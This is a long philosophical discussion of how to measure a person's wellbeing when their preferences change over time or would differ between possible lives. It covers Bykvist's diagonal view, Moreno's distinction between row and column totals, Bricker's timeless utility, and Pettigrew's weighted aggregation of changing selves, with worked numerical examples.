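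Hare counted only now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. This has the advantage of bringing a preference theory closer to a happiness theory, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the two would coincide only if the preferences were also restricted to the person's own conscious states. But Hare had no good reason within his own theory to exclude other preferences. If I must identify with another person's preferences, it is hard to see why I may leave out their hopes for the future. He excluded them by requiring everyone to have an overriding present preference for maximising the satisfaction of now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that this can easily look ad hoc.

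Hare himself suspected that "a full account of the matter would assign weight to all preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odd result of doing so. If a preference counts for more when more people have it, it should presumably also count for more when one person has it for longer. A preference that someone had for decades might then outweigh the one that replaced it, as in Parfit's example of the Venice donor.

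### The diagonal view

Bykvist gives the independent argument that Hare's restriction needs. On his diagonal view, a period is good for someone if they favour it while living it and bad for them if they disfavour it then, and the stronger the attitude, the better or worse the period is. In his version of Nagel's case, the person favours youth at strength 4 while young and the later period at strength 2 while living it, so youth is the better period.

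On this view, the answer does not depend on when we ask. We compare the same two numbers whether the person is twenty or seventy, so we can say whether their life is getting better or worse.

It also satisfies Bradley's strong form of the resonance constraint, on which a period is good for a person only if it appeals to them while they are living it. How much this helps depends on whether we accept the strong form. Dorsey requires only that a person have the desire at the time they benefit, so a later event can still benefit them. The strong form rests on judgments like the one about the astronaut's childhood.

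Finally, the diagonal view can compare periods of a life even when the person cannot understand one period while living in another. Bykvist imagines someone who as a child is too young to understand adult life, and as an adult is too old to remember childhood. The diachronic entries are blank because neither the child nor the adult can assess the other period, but the diagonal entries are filled in, so we need not call the periods incomparable.

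### When both selves prefer the other period

The diagonal view can imply that a period is worse even though the person prefers it throughout their life. It therefore conflicts with what Bykvist calls Pairwise Dominance, the principle that if a person prefers one period to another during both periods, the preferred period is better for them. He gives this example, where T1 and T2 are the two periods.

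| Attitudes at | towards T1 | towards T2 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | −2 | −4 |
| T2 | 4 | 2 |

During T1 the person dislikes their life and dreads T2 even more. During T2 they like their life, but look back on T1 even more fondly. They prefer T1 in both periods, so Pairwise Dominance implies that T1 is better. The diagonal entries are −2 and 2, so on the diagonal view T2 is better. Bykvist thinks the diagonal view is right, because the person dislikes T1 while living it and likes T2 while living it.

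The person might still favour T1 even if they remembered how much they disliked it at the time. Bykvist points out that their fondness might rest on an ideal rather than on having enjoyed T1. Someone who values discipline, for example, might look back with approval on a harsh training they know they hated.

Pairwise Dominance uses only the person's rankings, so it ignores whether they like or dislike either period. In another of Bykvist's cases, a person favours both periods to degree 20 at T1 and disfavours both to degree 20 at T2. They never prefer either period to the other, but T1, which they loved while living it, seems clearly better for them than T2, which they hated.

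With three periods, Pairwise Dominance can also lead to a contradiction in the ranking:

| Attitudes at | towards T1 | towards T2 | towards T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| T2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| T3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The person prefers T1 to T2 at both T1 and T2, so T1 is better than T2. They prefer T2 to T3 at both T2 and T3, so T2 is better than T3. But they prefer T3 to T1 at both T1 and T3, so T3 is better than T1. Each period is worse than one of the others, so none can be the best. On the diagonal view, all three are equally good because each diagonal entry is 2.

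The cycle arises because Pairwise Dominance takes into account only the person's preferences during the two periods being compared. It ranks T1 above T2 even though the person prefers T2 at T3. A more cautious principle would rank one period above another only if the person preferred it at every time in their life. This principle could never produce a cycle, and it would not rank these three periods. But it would still conflict with the diagonal view in the two-period example, because there the person prefers T1 throughout. So the cycle is a good reason to reject Pairwise Dominance as stated, but the case against the cautious version depends on our judgment about the person who hated T1 and liked T2.

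### What the diagonal leaves out

Bykvist argues that even if a person's wellbeing in each period depends only on their synchronic attitudes, their lifetime wellbeing need not. If it did, the writer who wanted posthumous fame would gain nothing from it. People also care about the order in which things happen. Bykvist would like to work hard before receiving gratitude, and prefers a relationship that starts badly and ends well to one that does the reverse. Looking at each moment separately leaves out such preferences, along with most plans and commitments.

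- A child grows up in adversity, hates it, and wishes for a fulfilling future, which eventually comes. In the matrix, the child disfavours childhood to degree 1 and favours adulthood to degree 2. Bykvist thinks that the later success does not make the childhood any less bad, but that finally getting the life one always wanted should count for something.
- A writer finishes a major work and falls into a coma, with no attitudes at all, just before the manuscript goes out and is published. It would be wrong to say that the time in the coma was a good period for the writer, as the time-of-object view implies. But the completion of a life's project should still make the life better.
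- An artist has a successful career that she cannot appreciate at the time because she is depressed. When she is older, she looks back and values what she achieved. Her later appreciation does not make the depressed years better, but it should improve her life as a whole.

Bykvist counts diachronic attitudes as contributing to lifetime wellbeing but not to temporal wellbeing. On this view, when someone's wish about another time comes true, their life has a better overall structure, which makes it better for them without making any particular period better. We can say that this good has no date, or that it belongs to the time of the wish and the time the wish is about, taken together.

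Bykvist uses an example to show why he does not place the good in one of the periods. At T1, a person disfavours T1 to degree 2 and favours T2 to degree 2. At T2, they disfavour T1 to degree 4 and favour T2 to degree 4. The time-of-desire view assesses each period by adding up all the attitudes the person has during it. Both periods total zero, so on this view the person's life has not improved, although they went from disliking it to liking it. Bykvist constructs a similar example against the time-of-object view, which adds up all the attitudes a person ever has towards each period.

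This lets the author's wish for fame count, but also Ellie's wish for rock music. If her teenage desire was unconditional and her friends book the band, her life includes one more satisfied diachronic attitude. Bykvist can say it counts for very little, since he leaves the weight of diachronic attitudes open. He suggests the weight may depend on how long the person had the attitude, how it arose, how closely their earlier and later selves are connected, and whether the thing they wanted was objectively valuable. So the diagonal view keeps abandoned desires out of the comparison between periods, but does not solve the problem they raise for judging a whole life.

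### Moreno's two questions

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that asking which period is better runs together two different questions. She puts her own numbers into Nagel's case:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Each row total adds up a person's attitudes at one time, giving 5 for youth and 4 for old age. Each column total adds up the person's attitudes towards one period, giving 7 for youth and 2 for old age. The diagonal view gives 10 and 7. Youth comes out ahead on all three, but by different margins, and with other numbers the three methods could rank the periods differently. Bykvist's diagonal comparison needs only ordinal numbers, but adding entries requires that a 10 be twice a 5.

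Moreno illustrates her questions with a watch and a ring that someone receives when young and keeps for life. The young self loves the watch and dislikes the ring, and the old self feels the reverse. We can ask how well the person's attitudes towards both objects are satisfied when they are young, by adding along a row. We can also ask how good the ring is for them over their life, by adding down a column. We clearly don't have to choose between these questions. The difference is easy to miss when the objects are periods of time, because a period is both when a person has attitudes and what the attitudes are about.

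On Moreno's view, the row totals measure how well off someone is during a period, and the column totals measure how good that period is for them. A friend who wants to comfort someone when they are worst off should look at the rows. A person deciding whether to create a life with an additional period in it should look at the column for that period, since its total is what the period adds. Dorsey had already defended the time-of-desire view with a similar distinction between what makes a time valuable and what determines someone's welfare at that time.

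Moreno can use this distinction to answer Bykvist's examples, because one of her two measures shows an improvement in each. In the example where both rows come to zero, the columns come to −6 and 6, so the later period is better for the person even though they are no better off in it. In his example against the time-of-object view, both columns come to zero and the rows come to −6 and 6, so the person is better off later.

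Moreno also explains why the diagonal view seems right, although she thinks it is wrong. Someone who loves grapes may know that they will dislike them in old age. If asked about having grapes then, they may answer favourably, but only because they would like grapes now. Moreno calls this attitude counterfactual, since the person doesn't actually care whether their older self eats grapes. If the young and old selves would each leave the other to live as they like, only the diagonal entries represent actual attitudes, so only those count. But if the young self really objects to the old self's quiet life, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that objection when judging how well off the young self is.

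This is a plausible account of many ordinary examples. A twenty-year-old who says that a quiet life would be awful often means only that it would be awful at twenty. Moreno notes that people do regret hard times in their past, but probably seldom as strongly as they disliked them at the time. If we replace the merely counterfactual entries in her table with zeros, the rows, the columns and the diagonal all give 10 and 7, so there is nothing left to dispute.

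But Bykvist's matrix is supposed to contain only unconditional attitudes towards the life the person actually leads, so any confusion must lie in our intuitions about his examples. We can check this with examples where the attitude is clearly actual. The child in adversity really wants a fulfilling adulthood, and the girl really wants to be an astronaut. Neither of them means only that they would like it now. It still seems wrong to say that their later success made their childhoods go better, and Moreno's explanation does not account for this.

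She suggests that a young person in such a position might say that knowing and hoping for a better future made life worth living. That may well be true, but hope helps a child whether or not it comes true. Suppose two children have equally miserable childhoods and equally strong hopes, but only one grows up to have the life they hoped for. The row totals imply that this child had the better childhood. If we think the two childhoods went equally well, then the benefit came from the hope itself, which both children had at the time. The diagonal view can count this benefit because, as Bykvist suggests in discussing pleasure about the past, a person can care now about having a pleasant feeling now. The friend who wants to offer comfort would also go by how the person feels, without needing to know how their hopes turn out.

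Moreno's distinction is sound, even if her explanation of the diagonal view's appeal is incomplete. There are three separate questions: how well a person's attitudes at one time are satisfied, how good a period is by all the attitudes they ever have towards it, and how much they like the period while living it. The diagonal view measures only the last, which is closest to what we usually mean when we say that someone had a happy or miserable childhood.

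For a whole life, the disagreement is about how much weight to give each attitude. The entries in Moreno's table add up to 9, while the diagonal entries alone add up to 17. The difference of 8 is the young self's dislike of a quiet old age plus the old self's dislike of an adventurous youth. Moreno gives these attitudes the same weight as people's attitudes towards the life they are living at the time. Bykvist agrees that attitudes towards other periods count towards lifetime wellbeing, but does not say how much.

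## Combining earlier, present and later preferences into one ranking

If a person's attitudes at every age count towards how good their life is, we need a rule for combining them. In his account of prudence, Bricker proposes taking a timeless perspective to rank the lives a person could lead. This perspective takes into account what the person wants at every time without favouring any of them. The resulting ranking may not match any that the person ever had, and Bricker grants that the perspective is "abstract and artificial".

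### Adding and averaging

Bricker assumes that at each time *t* a person could give a number, u_t(w), to each way the world might go, *w*, including their whole life in it. The simplest way to combine these ratings is to add them up from birth to death:

Sum: U(w) = Σ u_t(w)

The alternative is to divide the sum by the length of the person's life:

Average: U(w) = Σ u_t(w) ÷ (time of death − time of birth)

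He then scores each possible life by the preferences the person would have in it. The two formulas rank lives of equal length in the same way, so we can only choose between them by looking at lives of different lengths.

Bricker describes a man who has had a successful life and learns that he has an incurable cancer. He can live through a final year of physical and mental decline and die at 51, or end his life at 50. He has always thought, and always would, that there is no value in prolonging life through such a decline, so at every age he rates the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. Adding up his ratings for each year of life gives the longer life 51 × 100 = 5,100 and the shorter one 50 × 101 = 5,050, so the sum favours a year he never wanted. The averages, 100 and 101, rank the two lives as he does. Bricker argues that the sum goes wrong because the longer life still gets credit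 in its last year for successes that came long before.

Each number rates a whole life, not just the year in which the person gives the rating, so the average does not favour a life merely for being short. Someone who wants to live long can rate the longer life higher throughout, and it will then usually have the higher average.

But the average can also override a preference that a person never wavers from, which was Bricker's complaint against the sum. Suppose that until she is fifty a woman rates a life of 51 years at 100 and a life of 50 years at 99. If she lives on, her last year is gloomy and she lowers both ratings, to 40 for the longer life and 30 for the shorter one. She prefers the longer life at every moment, yet it averages about 98.8 (5,040 ÷ 51), while the shorter life averages 99. The sum gives the right answer here, 5,040 to 4,950. A defender of the average could say that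 the 40 reflects real dissatisfaction with her life, but she would still rather have lived the extra year.

### Three ways to avoid combining preferences

Bricker's prudent act is the one that would turn out best for the person, whether or not they could know it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, also wants to combine a person's preferences at different times, but in a theory that people can use when they have to decide. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that becoming a parent would change what he valued.

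Pettigrew begins with theories that would make combining unnecessary. On one such theory, what a person ultimately values never changes. Suppose someone enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and a friend offers on Monday to bring them a tub on Friday. They should ask for chocolate, because they value the pleasure of eating on both days and only the flavour that gives them this pleasure changes. Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream, but not for everything else people want. If we extend the idea to all of a person's values, the best life is the one in which each moment goes best by the standards the person has at that moment, much as on the diagonal view.

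Pettigrew gives two counterexamples. Chinara badly wants to have written a novel but doesn't care for the process of writing one, and she knows that writers stop caring about having written a novel once they finish. If she writes it, she will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, but Pettigrew thinks writing it would still be rational. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values fairly well, and the police, which would gradually make her value conformity more. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Under the theory, she must join the police, however much the job would change her. Pettigrew thinks this gives her current values too little weight. He also rejects the opposite extreme, on which only her current values matter, because she could then never have reason to outgrow them.

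Another option is to follow the values a person wishes they had. Someone may enjoy reality television but wish they enjoyed Handel. Pettigrew replies that such wishes can change too. A person who is happy not to want children may become a parent who is happy to want them, so the original problem returns. He also sees no reason to give a wish about one's values priority over the values themselves, since a person could remove the conflict by giving up either. In a review that shares the title of Pettigrew's book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that this proposal deserves more than the three pages it gets, especially because higher-order values reappear in a later chapter. This is a fair complaint. In Pettigrew's theory each self rates the world outside the person, so a wish to have different values has to be represented elsewhere, most naturally in the weights given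 to different selves. Someone who wishes they were less serious could give more weight to a less serious future self.

Finally, one could treat people's values as opinions about what is objectively valuable. A change in values would then be a change of mind about the facts, and people already know how to deal with changes of that kind. Pettigrew objects that this requires far too many facts. Besides the fact that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, there would have to be a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and about exactly how much better it is.

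### What to combine

Pettigrew rejects these theories and instead treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as a group, then looks for the group's overall view. He could combine their rankings, as elections do, but rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Suppose three selves rate option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Two of them prefer A, and the averages are 7 for A and 3 for B. If they instead rate A at 5, 1 and 6, and B at 4, 10 and 4, each self still prefers the same option as before, but the averages are now 4 for A and 6 for B. Any rule based only on rankings must give the same result in both cases.

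Pettigrew combines the selves' ratings of outcomes first and brings in probabilities afterwards. He objects to combining the expected values that the selves give each option, because people can agree about an option for incompatible reasons. Suppose Maura and Noni are deciding whether to stay at home, which both rate at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura rates the film at 3 if it is a biopic of the president and −5 if it is a political drama, and she is 75% sure that it is a biopic. Noni rates it at 3 if it is a political drama and −5 if it is a biopic, and she is 75% sure that it is a political drama. Each gives going to the cinema an expected value of 1 (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5), so both want to go. But the average of their ratings is −1 whichever kind of film it is. Pettigrew thinks a group need not preserve this agreement, because it rests on conflicting beliefs.

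He uses only the person's present beliefs for the probabilities. All of a person's selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self uses its best estimate, including what it knows about the others' beliefs. The selves share no such aim for their values, so if the present self used only its own, the others could fairly say that it had ignored theirs.

### The rule at work

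Pettigrew calls his theory the Aggregate Utility Solution. It has three steps:

1. Describe the possible outcomes of each option in enough detail to include what the person will value at each time.
2. For each outcome, multiply each self's rating of it by that self's weight and add up the results. The weights must sum to one.
3. Multiply each outcome's total by the probability the person now gives it, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest score.

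Suppose someone now gives adopting a child a score of 4 and not adopting a score of 7. If they adopt, they will later score that life at 9. If they don't, they will later score the childless life at 6.

| | Present self | Later self | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Don't adopt | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

The person should adopt if the later self has more than half the weight, for example 0.6, and should not if the present self does, for example with 0.7. At equal weights both options score 6.5.

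Bricker's average weights each set of preferences by how long the person has it. If the person adopts at 34, lives to 85, and would have given the same ratings at every age before 34, the earlier preferences get a weight of 34/85, or 0.4, so adopting has the higher average. If the person faced the same choice at 60, it would not.

The example assumes that the person knows how their later self will feel. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that nobody can know this before an experience like becoming a parent, because only the experience can teach them what it is like. Pettigrew can treat ignorance about future values like any other ignorance, because his outcomes include what the person will value. Suppose the person thinks there is a two-thirds chance that they would rate life with a child at 9 and a one-third chance that they would rate it at 3. The expected rating is 7, and with weights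 of 0.4 and 0.6 the score for adopting becomes 5.8, less than the 6.4 for not adopting. Paul replies that the probabilities would have to come largely from other parents' experiences, and she doubts that a choice based on other people's reports is authentic, or really the person's own. This problem matters less to someone judging afterwards how well the life went, who can find out whether the later rating was 9 or 3.

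### Why a weighted average?

Pettigrew bases his argument for averaging on a principle he calls Minimal Mutilation, that the combined ratings should stay as close as possible to the ratings they combine. In a simple case, there is a single later self, who rates adopting at 9 and not adopting at 6. If we plot each self's pair of ratings as a point, the present self is at (4, 7) and the later self is at (9, 6). A proposed compromise of (7, 8) is 3.2 units from the present self and 2.8 from the later one. The weighted average (7, 6.4) is closer to both, at 3.1 units from the present self and 2.0 from the later one. In general, for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self.

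This is a good reason to use some weighted average, if distance on the map is the right measure of how far a compromise departs from a self's values. But it doesn't help us choose which one, because every point on the line between the two selves passes the test, including the endpoints, where one self has all the weight.

The rule also has a technical problem, because its recommendation can reverse when we describe the same choice in more detail. Pettigrew illustrates this with another adoption. A person is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. They rate becoming her parent at 2 and not becoming her parent at 1, and they know that they will give the same ratings in five and ten years' time, so adopting wins. But their attitudes to introverts and extroverts will change. In five years, for example, they will rate whichever temperament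 they then think more likely at 6 and the other at −10. If we describe the outcomes in terms of Sophie's actual temperament and give the person's selves equal weights, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1, so not adopting wins.

Matthias Hild raised this problem and showed that it affects any method that averages ratings before bringing in probabilities. Pettigrew thinks he can solve it. He holds that reasons come before verdicts, which suggests using the more detailed description, since it includes what the person's attitude to parenthood is based on. But Hild also constructed a case in which each further level of detail reverses the recommendation, without end, so there would be no most detailed description to use. Real people's values probably don't have nearly that much detail. Even so, anyone who uses the rule has to decide how much detail to include when describing a life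 before they can say which life it ranks highest.

### Putting different selves on one scale

These examples assume that both selves' ratings are on the same scale, which lotteries cannot establish. If we multiply the later selves' ratings by three, giving 27 for the life with a child and 18 for the life without, the new ratings represent those selves' preferences just as accurately as the old ones. But with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, adopting then scores 10.9 and not adopting scores 10.3, whereas the original ratings gave 5.5 and 6.7. Choosing a scale for the later selves therefore has the same effect as choosing a weight for them.

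One remedy, which Pettigrew calls the Zero-One Rule, is to treat the lottery method's 0 and 1 as comparable between selves. A self who cares passionately about the choice then counts no more than one who barely minds. Another remedy is to match intervals. If a person's present and later selves care equally about avoiding a bad headache, for example, the difference between having one and not having one can serve as a common unit. Judging that they care equally is itself a comparison of the kind we wanted to justify. But it is easier to make about one person than about two strangers, because much of what someone cares about, including headaches, stays fairly constant as they age. Pettigrew thinks that comparisons within a life are possible even if economists were right to doubt comparisons between people.

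The choice of zero can matter as well as the choice of unit. If each self has the same weight whichever option the person chooses, adding a constant to one self's ratings raises both options' scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. But Pettigrew lets the weights differ between outcomes. Suppose the later self gets 0.3 if the person adopts and 0.5 if they don't, perhaps because parenthood would change them more. Then adopting scores 5.5 and not adopting 6.5. If we subtract 10 from the later ratings, which moves only the zero, adopting scores 2.5 and not adopting 1.5, so the ranking reverses. Bricker therefore has good reason to assume that both the zeros and the units of a person's ratings are comparable. He assumes this across time and across the different lives a person might lead, and argues that the second assumption is no more troubling than the first, because someone can change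 as much within one life as they would differ between two.

### What could fix the weights

Pettigrew does not think that rationality determines the weights, though he thinks some are more reasonable than others. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* summarises the two main considerations he offers. For future selves, he uses Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness. A future self should get more weight the more memories, values and other mental features it shares with the present one. This protects people from abandoning their values whenever another set would be better satisfied, which was the problem in Aneri's case.

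He argues that we should give weight to our past selves' different values if we now benefit, justly, from sacrifices they made. Suppose a woman went without things at thirty to save money, hoping it would one day pay for a school in her home village, and at sixty she lives comfortably on it. On this view she should give that hope some weight even if she has lost interest in the school. The principle gives less support to the old wish of the writer who stops wanting posthumous fame on the day he dies. His earlier selves sacrificed a great deal for the manuscript, but he gets little from it now that he doesn't care about fame and has no time left. If his old wish matters, it must be for another reason, such as the cooperation between earlier and later selves that Dorsey describes.

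Burri doubts that this approach gives much practical guidance. Her main example is Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires. If he accepts, he can't change his mind later. He would like to accept, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should accept. Burri points out that the rational part of the theory doesn't support this, because with other weights it would imply that Fernando should refuse. She allows that it can serve as a kind of check, since a choice that maximises no weighted average of a person's values is worth reconsidering.

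Connectedness supports accepting, because Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one. But Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same argument, she should choose the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. As Burri says, Pettigrew could add moral considerations to his list, but he could add others too, and his theory does not rank them. She still recommends the book, because she believes decision theory can't do much better.

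Fernanda's case is a stronger objection to a theory of what to do than to a theory of welfare, because giving to charity may be the better choice without being better for Fernanda. If we ask only how well Fernando's and Fernanda's lives go for them, the moral quality of the portraits seems irrelevant, and treating the two alike is not a problem for a theory of welfare.

Connectedness has a different problem as a guide to welfare because its weights depend on when the person chooses. Suppose Fernando can join or leave the charity scheme at any time for a small fee. At forty, his values then count for most, so he pays £50 to join. At seventy, his new values count for most, so he pays £50 to leave. He is outside the scheme again and £100 poorer. Arif Ahmed has made a similar objection to Parfit's defence of caring less about one's distant future, and Pettigrew replies that someone who can be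 exploited in this way need not be irrational. That may be right, since each payment makes sense by the values Fernando has at the time. But it doesn't tell us whether joining was good for him. The answer would be yes at forty and no at seventy, which is the instability that Bykvist objected to in relative accounts of welfare. A measure of lifetime wellbeing needs fixed weights, like Bricker's.

### Agreement between selves

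Some philosophers hold that principles of justice are the ones people would agree to in a suitably fair situation. In *Prudence and Justice* (2004), Bruckner extends this idea to a single life, deriving principles of prudence from a hypothetical agreement between a person's conflicting preferences. The present self is one party among several, and it cannot set terms in its own favour merely because it is making the decision.

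The difficulty is that the outcome depends on how we imagine the parties. Suppose that in the adoption case each party speaks for one set of preferences without knowing which. Parties who thought they were equally likely to speak for either self would compare simple averages and find a tie at 6.5. More cautious parties might try to avoid the lowest rating, and so reject adoption, because its lowest rating is 4 and the lowest for remaining childless is 6. Parties who cared how long each set of preferences lasts might agree with Bricker and choose adoption at 34. The description of the parties therefore decides the case, much as the weights do for Pettigrew, though it may be easier to argue about whether a procedure is fair than about whether 0.6 is the right number.

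It is also unclear which preferences the ranking should include. The person will have a parent's preferences only if they adopt. Including those preferences would let them influence whether they ever exist, but leaving them out would ignore the rating of 9 that the person would go on to give their life as a parent.

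## Comparing lives that would give you different preferences

A choice such as adopting a child may change what a person wants, so that some of their preferences would depend on which option they chose. We then have to decide whether we can judge one life by preferences the person would have had only in another.

### Choices that change the chooser

Bykvist (2007) gives two examples in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. A philosopher can take a teaching post at Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever he does, he will come to prefer it to the other. A woman is deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short, and prefer being single. If she stays single, she will be less demanding and prefer being married. Knowing that the philosopher will endorse his choice and the woman will regret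 hers does not tell us which life is better for either of them.

We can extend the attitude matrix to such cases by replacing the periods with possible lives, so that each row shows the attitudes the person would have if they led one of them. Bykvist's numbers for the two patterns fit his examples like this:

| Attitudes if living in | towards Oxford | towards Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0 | −2 |
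| Sweden | 6 | 8 |

| Attitudes if | towards marriage | towards single life |
|---|---|---|
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist simplifies these cases too, by assuming that the lives are equally long and that the person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so there are no conflicts between youth and old age. Each number represents an attitude towards a life as a whole, including any satisfaction or regret it contains. All the attitudes are rational, autonomous and about the person's own life.

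The problem extends beyond desire theories. Some philosophers think that a good life consists of objectively worthwhile things that the person endorses. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, these philosophers may use the woman's preference to break the tie, but then they need to know which of her possible preferences to use.

### Bricker's three analyses

Bricker says that a person is ideally prudent if the life he leads satisfies his preferences better than any other life open to him would have. He points out that "his preferences" could mean either the preferences the person ends up with or whichever preferences he would have in the life being assessed.

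Analysis 1 compares lives by the preferences a person has in the life they lead. Let U_w(w′) be the timeless utility of a life w′ by the preferences the person has in w, which is the average of the ratings they give w′ over the whole of w. A person who leads life w is ideally prudent if U_w(w) ≥ U_w(w′) for every life w′ open to them. In the matrix, this means that no number in w's row is higher than w's own.

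Bricker's counterexample is a pill that would turn a man into the willing slave of a wicked master. He would judge his own life miserable, but the pill would also give him a bias towards the actual, so that he always preferred what happened to what might have happened. Suppose that as a slave he would rate his life at −5 and the free life at −10, while as a free man he would rate his life at 20. On Analysis 1, he is ideally prudent if he takes the pill, because as a slave he would rate the slave's life above the free one. Bricker adds that people born with this bias could never fail to be prudent on this analysis, however badly they lived.

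Analysis 1 also cannot help someone who is still deciding. The philosopher cannot consult the preferences he will end up with until he has chosen between Oxford and Sweden.

Analysis 2 instead judges each life by the preferences the person would have in it, and compares the results. A person who leads w is ideally prudent if U_w(w) ≥ U_w′(w′) for every life w′ open to them. This analysis compares the slave's −5 with the free man's 20, so taking the pill is the least prudent thing he could do.

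Bricker tests Analysis 2 on a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. His alternative is to give up philosophy and drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country living and would go on hating it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies, and would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. On Analysis 1, the taxi driver was prudent to stay, because he prefers New York. On Analysis 2, the philosopher does better by moving. Bricker thinks this is correct, because he thinks it does not matter how the man would have felt about Wyoming if he had never gone there.

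His dislike of the country before the move still counts, because timeless utility covers his whole life. Suppose he rates the Wyoming life at 1 until he moves at thirty and at 9 from then until he dies at eighty. His average is 6 (30 × 1 + 50 × 9, divided by 80), which is higher than the 4 he would average as a taxi driver who rates his own life at 4 throughout. If he moved at sixty, the average would be only 3, and he should stay in New York. So Analysis 2 ignores his opinion of Wyoming if he remains a taxi driver, but counts the same opinion if he later moves there.

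Moving to Wyoming does not settle how the rest of the man's life will go, so Bricker needs a separate rule for single acts. An act is ideally prudent if it leaves open the best life still available, according to Analysis 2. This rule can be bad advice for people who will not follow through. If the man's best available life is in Wyoming but depends on years of hard work he would never do, moving still counts as prudent, even if his life there would turn out worse than a life driving a taxi.

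Analysis 2 also seems to imply that a person should take a drug that would leave them satisfied with anything. Bricker considers avoiding this with Analysis 0, which values a life by adding up the timeless utilities that all of the person's possible selves give it, including those who lead other lives. If most of these selves find drugged contentment contemptible, the drugged life comes out worse than the alternative.

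Bricker rejects this because the reckless selves would help to judge the sensible ones, as well as the other way round. For every mistake he might have made, he says, there is a possible self who made it, and together they are "a pretty shabby lot". He sees no reason why their opinions should affect how prudent he has been.

Bricker therefore combines a person's preferences across times but not across possible lives. This is defensible if the aim is to assess one life. The man who hated the country at twenty-five and the contented philosopher of fifty are stages of the same life, so what either one does is part of the other's life. The taxi driver and the philosopher don't share a life, because if one of them exists the other does not.

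### How two plausible principles conflict

Bykvist argues that finding the right preferences to consult is not enough to solve the problem, because two natural ways of basing welfare on attitudes contradict each other. One is about what is good for a person, and the other about what is better for them.

He defines goodness in terms of favouring, because preferring is not enough. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they feel neutral about not having a headache and dislike having one. If satisfying this preference made life positively good, we could improve our lives by acquiring preferences against all sorts of pains and then avoiding the pains. To favour something is to be positively oriented towards it, for example by being glad when it happens or seeing it in a good light. The two principles are:

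- **World-Bound Well-Being:** a life is good for a person if and only if they would favour it while leading it.
- **Dominance:** if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, the preferred life is better for them.

Dominance is the version of the Pairwise Dominance principle that applies to lives instead of periods. It looks hard to deny, since it applies only when the person would prefer the same life whichever one is chosen. In the grid below, w1 and w2 are the two lives.

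| Attitudes in | towards w1 | towards w2 |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0 | −2 |
| w2 | 8 | 6 |

1. In w1, the person is neutral towards her life, so by World-Bound Well-Being it is not good for her.
2. In w2, she favours her life, so by World-Bound Well-Being it is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so w1 is not better than w2.
4. In w1 she prefers w1 (0 against −2), and in w2 she also prefers w1 (8 against 6), so by Dominance w1 is better than w2.

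Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether the person favours, disfavours or is neutral towards the life she leads. It does not depend on comparing the strength of attitudes between the two lives, so someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless still has to give up one of the principles.

### Ways out that Bykvist rejects

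One response is to count only the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed, including about how their attitudes would change. A bachelor who learns that he would not favour being married if he married might stop wanting to marry, because he sees no point in a marriage he would not value. Bykvist accepts this for people who want to marry only if they would still want to be married afterwards. But someone who believes that marriage is sacred may want to be married even if he would come to dislike it, so his informed married and unmarried selves can still disagree. They would agree if ideal attitudes were defined as those that track objective worth, but then these attitudes could no longer break ties, because an ideal self would be indifferent between two equally worthwhile lives.

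We could instead make welfare relative to each set of attitudes, which Bykvist treats as a last resort. Relative to her attitudes in w1, neither life in the grid is good for the person, and relative to her attitudes in w2, both are. This removes the contradiction but, as with periods of a life, doesn't answer the original question of whether w2 would be good for her.

A third proposal uses the person's actual preferences, much as Analysis 1 does. If the philosopher goes to Oxford, Oxford is better for him, and if he goes to Sweden, Sweden is. Bykvist thinks this makes deliberation pointless. The philosopher would have to know which life he was going to lead before he could work out which was better, and once he believes he is going to Oxford, he has nothing left to decide. Calling an option right if it would look best once chosen would not help, because both careers would then be right, and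 neither marrying nor staying single would be.

Alternatively, "actual" could always refer to the preferences people have in the real world, even when we assess lives that never happened. If the philosopher really went to Oxford, we would judge his possible life as a fiddler by an Oxford don's tastes, however much he would have changed in Sweden. Bykvist objects that a preference theory should adapt to what a person is like in the life we are assessing. We can also compare the possible lives of a child who was never conceived, but the proposal gives no answer there because the child has no actual preferences.

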